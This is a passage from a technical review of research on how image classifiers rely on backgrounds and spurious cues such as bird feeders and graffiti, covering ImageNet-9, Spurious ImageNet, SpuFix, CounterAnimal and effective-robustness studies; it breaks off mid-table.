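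The network trained on backgrounds unrelated to the label classified 73.2% of original photographs correctly, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training. The network trained on same-group backgrounds, which still predicted the label, scored only 75.0%. Most of the loss therefore comes from training on pasted pictures, and removing the background cue lowered accuracy by only about two more points. Better cutting and pasting might recover much of the larger loss, which is one reason researchers later tried to automate background swapping in training.

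### Better models use backgrounds more and depend on them less

In *Noise or Signal*, more accurate models are better at classifying images from backgrounds alone, but they lose less accuracy when the background is changed. The paper's summary describes them as depending on backgrounds less, while its introduction describes them as exploiting background correlations more and being more robust to changes of background. The least accurate of the five ImageNet networks, a MobileNet, scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone, and its accuracy was 13.6 points lower with backgrounds from random classes than with backgrounds from the same class as the object. The most accurate network scored 20.6% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 7.8 points.

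Both can happen if a network improves at reading backgrounds but improves even more at reading objects. Say that in an older network a typical background adds 2 to the logit of its group and a typical object adds 1. In a newer one the background adds 3 and the object adds 5. Given only a background, the newer network has stronger evidence to go on. When the object and the background point to different groups, the older network follows the background and the newer one follows the object. (The numbers are invented.)

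More accurate networks depend less on backgrounds in the sense that a wrong background changes fewer of their answers, but they still learn from backgrounds. The trend is also loose. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 had similar ImageNet accuracy, at 77.2% and 77.6%, but their background gaps were 11.9 and 6.0 points.

Newer models do much better on the pasted pictures. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that a large CLIP model correctly classified 91.9% of the random-background images. Accuracy rose to 95.2% when they first isolated the object with a segmentation program, so at least a few errors still came from the surroundings. However, they used the correct label to help choose the segment, so 95.2% is an upper estimate of what the method could do in practice.

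### Backgrounds at a measured distance

ImageNet-9 only distinguishes matching backgrounds from mismatched ones, though some mismatches are worse than others. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) introduced ImageNet-OOC1k, which places objects on backgrounds at graded distances from their class. They removed the objects from 1,137 validation photographs and used an inpainting program to fill the holes with plausible scenery. They then pasted cut-out objects from 918 classes onto 260 of these scenes, producing 953,862 pictures, and tested 35 models on them.

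The measure of distance comes from classifiers. It compares the final layer's weights wₖ for different classes, and the distance between classes i and j is

dᵢⱼ = 1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they have nothing in common. Bersch and colleagues averaged it over ten classifiers, after putting them on a common scale. For each scene they then ranked the other classes by their distance from the class originally photographed there.

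Accuracy fell in all 35 models as the distance grew. It dropped by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 farthest, with an average drop of 14.5. CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP all showed the same pattern.

When the object was removed from the scenes, six representative models still named it correctly in 13.3% of them on average, choosing from 1,000 classes. This is close to the 14.4% scored by the AlexNet trained on backgrounds, although these six were ordinary models that had never trained on images with the object removed. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 3% expected by chance. Others, such as "seashore" for a coast, were reasonable descriptions of what was left.

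Inpainting makes these pictures look more natural than black rectangles do, but it carries a risk that Xiao and colleagues deliberately avoided. A program trained on photographs might fill a hole in a flower with an insect, restoring the evidence it was supposed to remove. Bersch's team chose the regions by hand, repeated the inpainting where necessary and kept only scenes that passed inspection.

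### Checking for effects of the pasting

The fall in accuracy could also come from how the pictures were made, for example if distant objects happened to be smaller or more badly cut out. The team placed and scaled objects without regard to distance, then checked 18 properties, including size, position and outline complexity. None had a correlation with distance stronger than 0.027.

They also re-estimated the fall after accounting for size, position and the average difficulty of each scene and cut-out. It shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9 but remained clear in every model. On a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, adding measures of the visibility of the pasted edges made almost no difference. These checks can't rule out an effect from visual mismatches between particular objects and scenes, such as a brightly lit animal in a dark forest, if such mismatches are more common at large distances.

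The steady decline also holds only on average. As the distance grew, accuracy fell or stayed the same in 184 of the 260 scenes and rose in the other 76. It usually fell in nature scenes, and rose more often in scenes with roads, rooms and other signs of people. The researchers suggest that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this.

### What the distance means

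The result could be circular, because the distance comes from classifiers' own weights. Direct reuse of the same models doesn't seem to explain it, since accuracy fell by 13.3 points in models from families that had no part in defining the distance, compared with 15.4 points in those that had. When the team defined new distances by training simple classifiers on the features of three other networks, which had learned without labels, accuracy fell by an average of 12.0 points.

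Other definitions of similarity gave different curves. Accuracy fell and then rose when distance was the number of steps between two classes in WordNet. It did the same when the team used one of the label-free networks to measure how similar the classes' photographs were. With CLIP's text vectors for the class names, average accuracy fell and then rose above its starting level. The paper's subtitle mentions "semantic distance", which overstates the result if read as difference in meaning.

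A likely reason is that a classifier's weights reflect shared surroundings as well as shared appearance. In an invented example, three features respond to water, feathers and wood, with weights of (3, 2, 0) for "pelican" and (3, 0, 2) for "canoe". The cosine distance between the two sets of weights is 1 − 9/13, or about 0.31. Without the water feature it would be 1. The weights are close only because pelicans and canoes both appear on water, and the two classes are far apart in WordNet.

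The same weights determine how a background affects the scores. A stretch of water raises the logits for both "pelican" and "canoe", so a canoe pasted where a pelican used to be is still fairly easy to classify. A bookcase pasted there is harder, because the water raises the logit for "pelican" but not the one for "bookcase". Some decline with this kind of distance is therefore expected from how a final layer works. The experiment measures the size of that decline and provides evidence that very different models arrange the classes in much the same way.

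### Objects that a network finds and then loses

Bersch and colleagues also looked for the stage at which a vision transformer goes wrong. Besides its 196 patches, ViT-B/16 has an extra position, the class token, which collects information from them. The final layer normally classifies the image from that token alone. The team also applied this layer to each patch to see which class it would predict there.

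In some of the wrong answers, many patches pointed to the object's class but the class token did not. The researchers call these cases "found but lost". Until the second-to-last block of layers, the patches and the token both moved towards the object. In the last block, the patches kept moving towards it while the token moved away. The correct class was among the token's five highest scores in 98.7% of these cases, usually in second place.

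To test whether the lost answers could be recovered, the team wrote a rule that replaces the first answer with the second when the two scores are close, the patches supporting the second answer form a tighter cluster than those supporting the first, and the two classes are not too similar. On 75,000 pictures, the rule recovered 4,277 lost answers and spoiled 456 correct ones. With some other corrections, accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

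The researchers chose the rule's thresholds on the same 75,000 pictures, so the gain on new pictures could be smaller. The rule also helped in four other vision transformers, one of which averages its patches instead of using a class token. The cause is unclear. Patches exchange information in every layer, so a patch that points to the object may not have detected it on its own. Most of the fall in accuracy at large distances came from a different kind of error, in which few patches pointed to the object.

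### Real animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used real photographs instead of pasted images in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They built a dataset called CounterAnimal from pictures of ImageNet animals on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each combination of animal and background, and kept the animal classes for which accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group.

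The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Easy backgrounds also tend to be more common. The researchers searched a collection of web training images and counted 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. For a few animals, such as the arctic fox, the two counts were nearly equal.

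Wang and colleagues then tested many other models, with all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as possible answers:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1k | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION, 400 million images | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
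| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2 billion filtered images | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

The researchers conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these background changes. For example, OpenAI's larger CLIP and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored nearly the same on the easy photographs, but on the hard ones CLIP fell to 70.3% and ViT-B/16 to 75.0%. Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered images had smaller drops, while training on five times as many LAION images made little difference.

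They also give a theoretical reason to doubt that training on captions prevents reliance on backgrounds. In a simplified model with one feature for the object and one for the background, they prove that CLIP's training links the caption to the background if the background is a strong and reliable enough cue. In an experiment with artificially coloured backgrounds, fine-tuning with CLIP's method was no more robust than ordinary supervised training, which is consistent with the proof.

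The comparison with ImageNet models is less convincing, because a CLIP model's errors determined which photographs count as hard. That selection accounts for some of the model's 30-point drop. When the team replaced the single caption, "A photo of", with an average over 80 phrasings, the drop shrank to 23.5 points on the same photographs. Other CLIP models share some of the same weaknesses, so the selection is likely to put them at a disadvantage too. If the team had used a ResNet-50's errors to choose the groups, ResNets would probably have looked worse. CounterAnimal shows that CLIP is sensitive to changes of scene, but not that ImageNet models are less sensitive in general.

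It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the surroundings in both groups with plain grey and cropped each picture to the animal. If backgrounds caused the whole difference, it should have vanished, but for a large CLIP model it only shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. For a version of CLIP that receives the animal's outline as an extra input, the difference shrank from 17.0 points to 15.2, but this is weaker evidence because the background was still part of the model's input.

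More than half of the original difference remained after the background was removed, which suggests that the hard photographs are also harder for other reasons. For example, the easy flamingos are in water and the hard ones are in the sky, so many of the hard ones must be flying, which changes their outline and probably puts them farther from the camera. Vultures show the opposite pattern, with the easy ones in the sky and the hard ones in trees. In real photographs, an animal's pose, size and lighting change with its surroundings. Pasting an animal onto different backgrounds keeps it the same but produces unrealistic images.

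## Objects and scenery that trigger a class without the object

The experiments on texture, faces and backgrounds all began with a guess about which cue mattered. Guessing works for obvious cues such as meadows, but few people would suspect that graffiti leads classifiers to predict "freight car". Nobody can check 1.28 million photographs by hand for everything that might accompany 1,000 classes, so researchers have instead worked out which of a network's features add most to a class's score and asked people what those features respond to.

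### Five neurons per class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The layer has 2,048 neurons, one for each number in the feature vector. They chose an adversarially trained network because its neurons are easier to interpret. Altering an image to raise a neuron's output produces changes that a person can recognise in such a network, whereas the changes are close to noise in an ordinary one.

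For each class k, they ranked the neurons by how much they add to the logit on average:

importance of neuron j = wₖⱼ × (average of hⱼ)

The researchers ranked the neurons by an average taken over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and kept the top five. They illustrated each neuron with the five images that activated it most, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. One heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

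Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each neuron responded to part of the main object, to a separate object or to the background. A neuron counted as spurious for a class if at least three workers chose a separate object or the background, and as core otherwise. The first study covered 232 classes and found that 160 of 1,160 neurons were spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. One neuron that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for ibexes, marmots and skis but core for valleys and volcanoes.

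Singla and Feizi added noise to the same regions to find out whether other networks use them. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of their pictures of drakes. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Drakes are an extreme case, since the four networks tested lost about as much accuracy, averaged over classes, from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

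This shows that disturbing the water can make a correct answer wrong, but not that water alone would make the network answer "drake". A feature is harmful if it triggers the class without the object.

### From a logit to a bird feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues designed their search to find harmful features. They also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though a different one, and a method they call neural PCA. The name comes from principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary.

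They begin by multiplying each entry of the feature vector by its weight for the class. For "hummingbird", this turns h into a list u with entries uⱼ = wⱼhⱼ, and the logit becomes

z = Σⱼ uⱼ + b

so each entry of u is the amount that one neuron adds to the hummingbird score.

Next they look at how these lists differ among the training photographs of hummingbirds. If ū is the average list, the differences u − ū have the covariance matrix

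C = Σ (u − ū)(u − ū)ᵀ

where the sum runs over those photographs. The eigenvectors of C are the components. The first, v₁, is the direction in which the photographs differ most, v₂ is the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to v₁, and so on. A component can combine many neurons, so a feeder that raises dozens of them slightly may still appear as one component.

The logit can then be split by component instead of by neuron. If sₗ is the sum of the entries of vₗ, component l contributes

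αₗ = sₗ × (vₗ · (u − ū))

to the score of a given photograph, and

z = Σₗ αₗ + Σⱼ ūⱼ + b

The last two terms are the same for every photograph, so the contributions αₗ account for all the differences in the hummingbird score.

Suppose there were only two neurons, with components v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and a photograph whose entries were 2 and 1 above average. Along v₁ the difference is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the entries of v₁ add up to 1.4, so α₁ = 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. Along v₂ the difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, and the entries add up to 0.2, so α₂ = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The two values sum to 3, the same as 2 + 1. If v₁ were the feeder component, the feeder would account for 2.8 of the 3 points by which this photograph exceeds the average hummingbird photograph.

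To see what a component responds to, the team starts from a plain grey image g and looks for the change δ, up to a fixed size, that makes αₗ(g + δ) as large as possible. For the second hummingbird component, the resulting image shows a feeder but no bird. If the network also labels this image "hummingbird" with high confidence, the component is probably harmful. Everything visible in the image comes from the network, whereas Singla and Feizi altered photographs that already contained the object and its surroundings.

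For each class, the team made such images for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten that the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher looked at each image, at the five training photographs with the highest αₗ, and at heat maps for all six. A component counted as spurious if the image mainly showed something other than the object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. A second person reviewed the 337 components marked as spurious and rejected 15, which left 322 in 233 classes.

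As a check, the team searched the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages collection for ones that scored high on a component but did not show the object. The adversarially trained network and three ordinary networks all assigned many of these photographs to the class. For the feeder component, many of the photographs they agreed on showed red flowers. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so the component probably responds to something feeders and flowers share, and "bird feeder" is too narrow a name for it.

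### Why one search found 630 features and the other 322

Neuhaus and colleagues had stricter criteria. They required a feature to emerge from a grey image and both judges to agree on it, while Singla and colleagues accepted any cue that three of five workers placed outside the object. The two teams also used different networks, and Neuhaus's team examined ten components per class while Singla's examined five neurons.

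The 630 also include repeats. For the class "groom", four of the five neurons respond to nearly the same pictures, and the workers marked three of them as spurious and one as core. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to the network that Singla and Feizi used, they got separate components for the bride, ceiling lamps and trees.

Yet the longer list misses some strong cues, including the hummingbird feeder, probably because it ranks neurons by their average contribution. If one neuron adds 6 to the hummingbird logit in the 15% of photographs with a feeder and nothing in the rest, while another adds 2 in every photograph, the first ranks lower because it adds only 0.9 on average. But it accounts for all the variation between photographs, so neural PCA, which measures variation, would pick it up. Neural PCA could in turn miss a cue that appears equally strongly in every picture of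 a class, because such a cue causes no variation.

Neither number is therefore an estimate of how many ImageNet classes have spurious features. Both searches also depended on adversarially trained networks, and Singla and colleagues found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. Such networks may use cues that ordinary networks hardly use, although the photographs that fooled three ordinary networks largely remove this concern. The searches may also have missed cues that ordinary networks use but adversarially trained ones do not.

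### Photographs of the cue alone

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of their features, each from a different class, into a test set called Spurious ImageNet. For each feature, the set has 75 real photographs that show the feature without the class object. A photograph was included only if two people agreed that it met this description and at least two of four classifiers still predicted the class.

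The score is the area under the curve, or AUC. For "hummingbird", it compares the 75 photographs of feeders and flowers with the 50 validation photographs of hummingbirds, which makes 3,750 pairs:

AUC = (pairs in which the hummingbird photograph gets the higher "hummingbird" probability) / 3,750

If 3,000 of the 3,750 pairs are in the right order, the AUC is 0.8. A perfect classifier would score 1, and random probabilities would give about 0.5. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually gave a higher "flagpole" probability to a flag without a pole than to a validation photograph of a flagpole.

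The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a classifier can score well and still mislabel many images. If it gave every photograph of a quill a probability of 0.99 and every page of handwriting 0.90, its AUC would be 1 even though it labelled every page "quill". One ConvNeXt-L, a large modern CNN, had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting.

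The selection of photographs is a bigger problem, because Spurious ImageNet includes only those that had already fooled two classifiers. It can therefore show which networks do better on hard cases, but not how often a feeder in an ordinary photograph leads to the wrong answer. A small side experiment comes closer to measuring that. It used ten photographs each of bird feeders, canals with buildings, and American flags, collected without consulting any network. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". Thirty photographs are few, and this network is unusually susceptible, but the cue alone was clearly enough to produce the wrong label in many of them.

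### The effect of training data

Averaged over the 100 classes, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.630. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet-1k scored between 0.748 and 0.882. Most networks did better if they had first trained on ImageNet-21k:

| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
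| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Neuhaus and colleagues had expected pretraining on ImageNet-21k to help with cues that have their own class in that dataset. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k removes those classes, and the three networks lost part of their gain. Some fine-tuned networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k still had AUCs of only about 0.5 for classes such as "flagpole" and "bakery".

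Both trends have exceptions. A small version of DeiT scored 0.851 with ImageNet-1k alone and 0.845 with pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The AUC of Swin-B, another transformer, rose from 0.808 to 0.877 during fine-tuning.

Pretraining on much larger collections of web images brought no further improvement. A large CLIP transformer trained on 2 billion captioned images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k scored 0.912, and a ConvNeXt-L trained the same way scored 0.879. The best network in this group, which had also learned from 300 million images collected by Google, scored 0.924, practically the same as the 0.921 of the best network pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

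The size of the gain from ImageNet-21k is less certain than its direction. A smaller ConvNeXt was one of the four classifiers used to choose the photographs, and related networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L may be unfairly low. None of the four was a vision transformer, and ViT-B/16 gained 0.067, compared with 0.107 for ConvNeXt-L. The pretrained networks are also more accurate in general, so some of their advantage may not come from having separate labels for the cues.

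### Subtracting the feeder

Once the logit is a sum of components, a spurious one can simply be left out. Neuhaus and colleagues call this SpuFix. For each class, it replaces the logit with

z(fixed) = z − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

where the sum covers only the class's spurious components. In the two-neuron example, this takes 2.8 off the hummingbird score. Negative contributions stay, because a low value on the feeder component doesn't mean the opposite of a feeder. The method requires no retraining and no new labels.

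To apply SpuFix to a different classifier, the team finds the matching direction in that network's own weighted features. This is the direction along which the class's training photographs vary most closely in step with αₗ in the original network. These are some of the results:

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
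| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-1k only | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5, ImageNet-1k only | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| BEiT-L/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

Part of the first network's drop in accuracy came from test images in which the object is missing or cropped out, as in many pictures labelled "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues count this part of the drop as an improvement.

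The large gain for that network is partly a result of the test's design, because the values of αₗ that define the fix also helped to select the photographs. The thirty photographs chosen without any network are a fairer check. With SpuFix, the number labelled "hummingbird" fell from six to three, "gondola" from eight to four and "flagpole" from seven to none. The team ran this check only on the network in which they had found the components. In the strongest networks the fix changes little, perhaps because the matched direction captures only part of how they represent a feeder. The fix also can't remove a cue that the original search missed.

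### Fifteen classes with no core neuron

All five neurons that Singla and colleagues examined were spurious in each of 15 classes, including "ski", "snorkel", "seat belt", "balance beam", "space bar" and "howler monkey". In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had workers outline the object in every picture from these classes, 19,097 for training and 750 for validation. The outlines let them remove the object and test whether a network still named it.

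Whether the object was painted grey, covered with a grey box, or covered with a box filled from a neighbouring part of the picture, a small DeiT choosing among all 1,000 classes still gave the original label more than half of the time.

The researchers then trained a new final layer for these 15 classes alone:

| | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object painted grey | 84.2% | 75.9% |
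| Grey box over the object | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Box covered with background | 81.2% | 67.4% |

Guessing would score about 7%. A grey shape still shows the outline of a ski or a snorkel, but the boxes hide that outline, and DeiT's accuracy was only a few points lower with them. The size of the box is also a clue, as with the black rectangles of Zhu and colleagues, so the figures probably overstate how much the scenery contributes. When noise was used instead of grey paint, both networks usually lost more accuracy from noise on the surroundings than from noise on the object.

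Most of these objects are small or far from the centre of the picture, and the standard cropping of test images sometimes removes them completely. A space bar is a plain strip below rows of much more detailed keys. Howler monkeys and baseball players are larger, but the monkeys nearly always appear among leaves and the players on a baseball field. *Corner Cases* describes a similar pattern across ImageNet, where objects are mostly large and central, and smaller ones tend to appear with stronger background cues.

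Moayeri and colleagues also ranked each class's training pictures by how strongly they activated the spurious neurons. Pictures of skis without snow or skiers ranked lowest, and an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised such pictures less often. Retraining DeiT's final layer on equal numbers of high- and low-ranked pictures reduced its accuracy on pictures with the object greyed out only slightly, from 84.2% to 81.3%. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the retrained network still used features learned in ordinary training.

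### Searches that use language models

In all of these searches, people had to look at pictures and name the cues. Newer methods do part of that work with models that connect images with text. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) add a final layer to CLIP, which represents images and phrases as vectors. They set the layer's weights for each class, such as "fire truck", to CLIP's vector for the class name, then train the layer on ImageNet-1k. Training moves the weights towards whatever helps to predict the label. The researchers then take phrases from automatic captions of the photographs, use a language model to remove those that name a class, and compare the vectors for the remaining phrases with the trained weights. A phrase scores highly for a class if its vector is much closer to that class's weights than to those of the least similar class.

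One of the phrases for "fire truck" was "firemen". The test of this phrase used 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k labelled every picture in the first set correctly, but it labelled only 5.3% of the second set "peafowl" and 93.4% "fire truck". ImageNet-1k has no class for firemen, so "fire truck" may be the closest label for them, as "flagpole" is for a flag. But "peafowl" was also an available label, and it was correct. Counting the "fire truck" labels as errors assumes that the generated pictures showed the bird clearly and contained no truck.

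*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models, which can answer "no" when asked whether an object is present. GPT-4 suggested up to 32 cues for each class, and an object detector ranked images by how clearly they showed each cue. The researchers then asked each model about the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-ranked images. On the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, five models reported an absent object in 5.2% to 18.8% of the images with the strongest cue and 0.2% to 1.9% of those without it. For LLaVA, one of the five, the strongest cue for "bird" was a feeder.

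These rates describe the worst cue found for each class, so a typical cue would cause fewer false reports. They are still useful evidence, because a model that can answer "no" doesn't have to pick the nearest class. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Telling LLaVA to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised its rate of false reports on Spurious ImageNet from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking it to describe the picture first cut the rate to 5.6%, but LLaVA then recognised fewer of the real objects in Hard ImageNet, especially those without their usual surroundings.

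A language model can only suggest cues that someone might think of. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) compares such suggestions with a search guided by the model under test. In the first method, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest an object without containing it. In the second, an image generator starts from those descriptions and adjusts its pictures until the tested model reports the object but an object detector does not. Both methods then search 5 billion web images for similar real photographs and keep groups that fool the tested model.

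For PaliGemma, one of three models in the study, the written descriptions led to 1,892 groups of photographs and the adjusted pictures to 3,895. The descriptions revealed expected links, such as water cannons for "fireboat". The adjusted pictures also revealed strings of beads for "leopard", possibly because some beads have a leopard pattern. No person checked most of these photographs, so some may contain the object.

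Other researchers have automated different steps. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a multimodal model to propose what a vision model relies on, test the idea on new images and revise it. On a benchmark with 18 types of reliance, revising the idea worked better than stopping at the first one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one image patch at a time and checks whether the patches that matter lie outside the object. It reports that vision transformers with the same design can differ greatly in their reliance on such patches, depending on how they were trained.

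Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also examine a network's internal features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They train a second network to reproduce the computations of a vision transformer using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each more likely to represent one recognisable thing. They then compare how strongly a feature is connected to a class with how often the two are active together in pictures of that class. They count a strong connection to a rarely present feature as spurious. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, this rule identified bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had found in a CNN using neural PCA.

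Chen and colleagues show results for only those two classes, and a person still has to look at the images to name each feature. Their rule can also miss spurious features, because it treats a feature as causal if it is strongly connected to the class and usually present, as the ice rink is in pictures labelled "puck".

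## Whether better scores, more data or targeted fixes remove shortcuts

Many of the experiments on texture, backgrounds and feeders used older models. Since then, models have become more accurate, and researchers have trained the largest ones on web-scale datasets and developed ways to train away particular shortcuts. Each of these changes could in principle end models' reliance on shortcuts, and each reduces it on some tests.

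### Higher accuracy

If models improve on ImageNet by getting better at recognising objects, they should also improve on other pictures of the same objects. Several test sets can be used to check this. ImageNet-C contains the damaged images from the texture experiments. ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches. ObjectNet has photographs of objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, drawn from 200 classes.

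*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plotted the accuracy of 204 models on ordinary test images against their accuracy on shifted ones. The 78 models with standard training lay close to a rising line. Accuracy on ordinary images accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, the re-creation of the test set (r² = 1.00), and for most of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for other tasks, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. More training images of the same kind, or longer training, moved a model along the same line.

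Higher accuracy on ImageNet therefore does bring higher accuracy on many other pictures, but the gap between the two can remain. In the simplest case, every model scores 12 points lower on the new images, so both scores rise together and the gap never changes. The real lines are straight on a scale of odds, not percentages. Suppose the odds of a correct answer are always half as good on the new images:

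| | Ordinary images | New images | Errors on new images per ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 75% (3 to 1) | 60% (1.5 to 1) | 1.6 |
| Better model | 90% (9 to 1) | 82% (4.5 to 1) | 1.8 |

The gap narrows from 15 points to 8 only because both scores are approaching 100%. The new images are still harder for the better model by the same factor.

To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues measure how far a model lies above the line. If β is the accuracy that the line predicts for the new images, the model's effective robustness is

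ρ = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

In the invented example, a model that scored 75% on ordinary images and 66% on new ones would have a ρ of 6 points. A positive ρ is not always an improvement, because a model can also end up above the line by losing accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst result from a run of similar video frames, but adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on that test by 8.5 points.

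Researchers had designed or trained 86 of the 204 models to be robust, but most of those 86 gained little or nothing on natural photographs. Effective robustness to damaged images, such as those in ImageNet-C, had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a good result on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that a model will handle new photographs well. Artwork was a partial exception, since combining two augmentation methods put a model 11.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R.

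ImageNet-A produced a bent line. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The bend comes from using a ResNet-50's mistakes to choose the pictures, so rapid progress on this set is partly a result of how its makers built it. (Spurious ImageNet and CounterAnimal have a similar problem.)

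The line also fails for some tasks. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples. Models that scored 95% on samples from hospitals seen in training scored between 50% (chance) and 95% on samples from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. ImageNet has many wrong labels, but they have not reversed the trend on ImageNetV2.

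Models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises with their accuracy on ImageNet, but this doesn't show which cues they use. A model that relies on bird feeders as a cue, for example, could gain accuracy on both, since both datasets' photographs come from web searches.

### Training on images from the web

CLIP lies well above the line. Its accuracy falls by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. CLIP differs from those models in several ways at once, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its smaller drop: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text used to name classes at test time, and the training objective.

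To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet-1k's training images. They trained one network on these images and their text with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two networks had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

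The reverse experiment kept web images and removed most of the language. The team took a network that had learned from 15 million Flickr images without any text. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as an ordinary label:

| Training on the Flickr images | ImageNet accuracy | Average on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
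| CLIP's method, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images only, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

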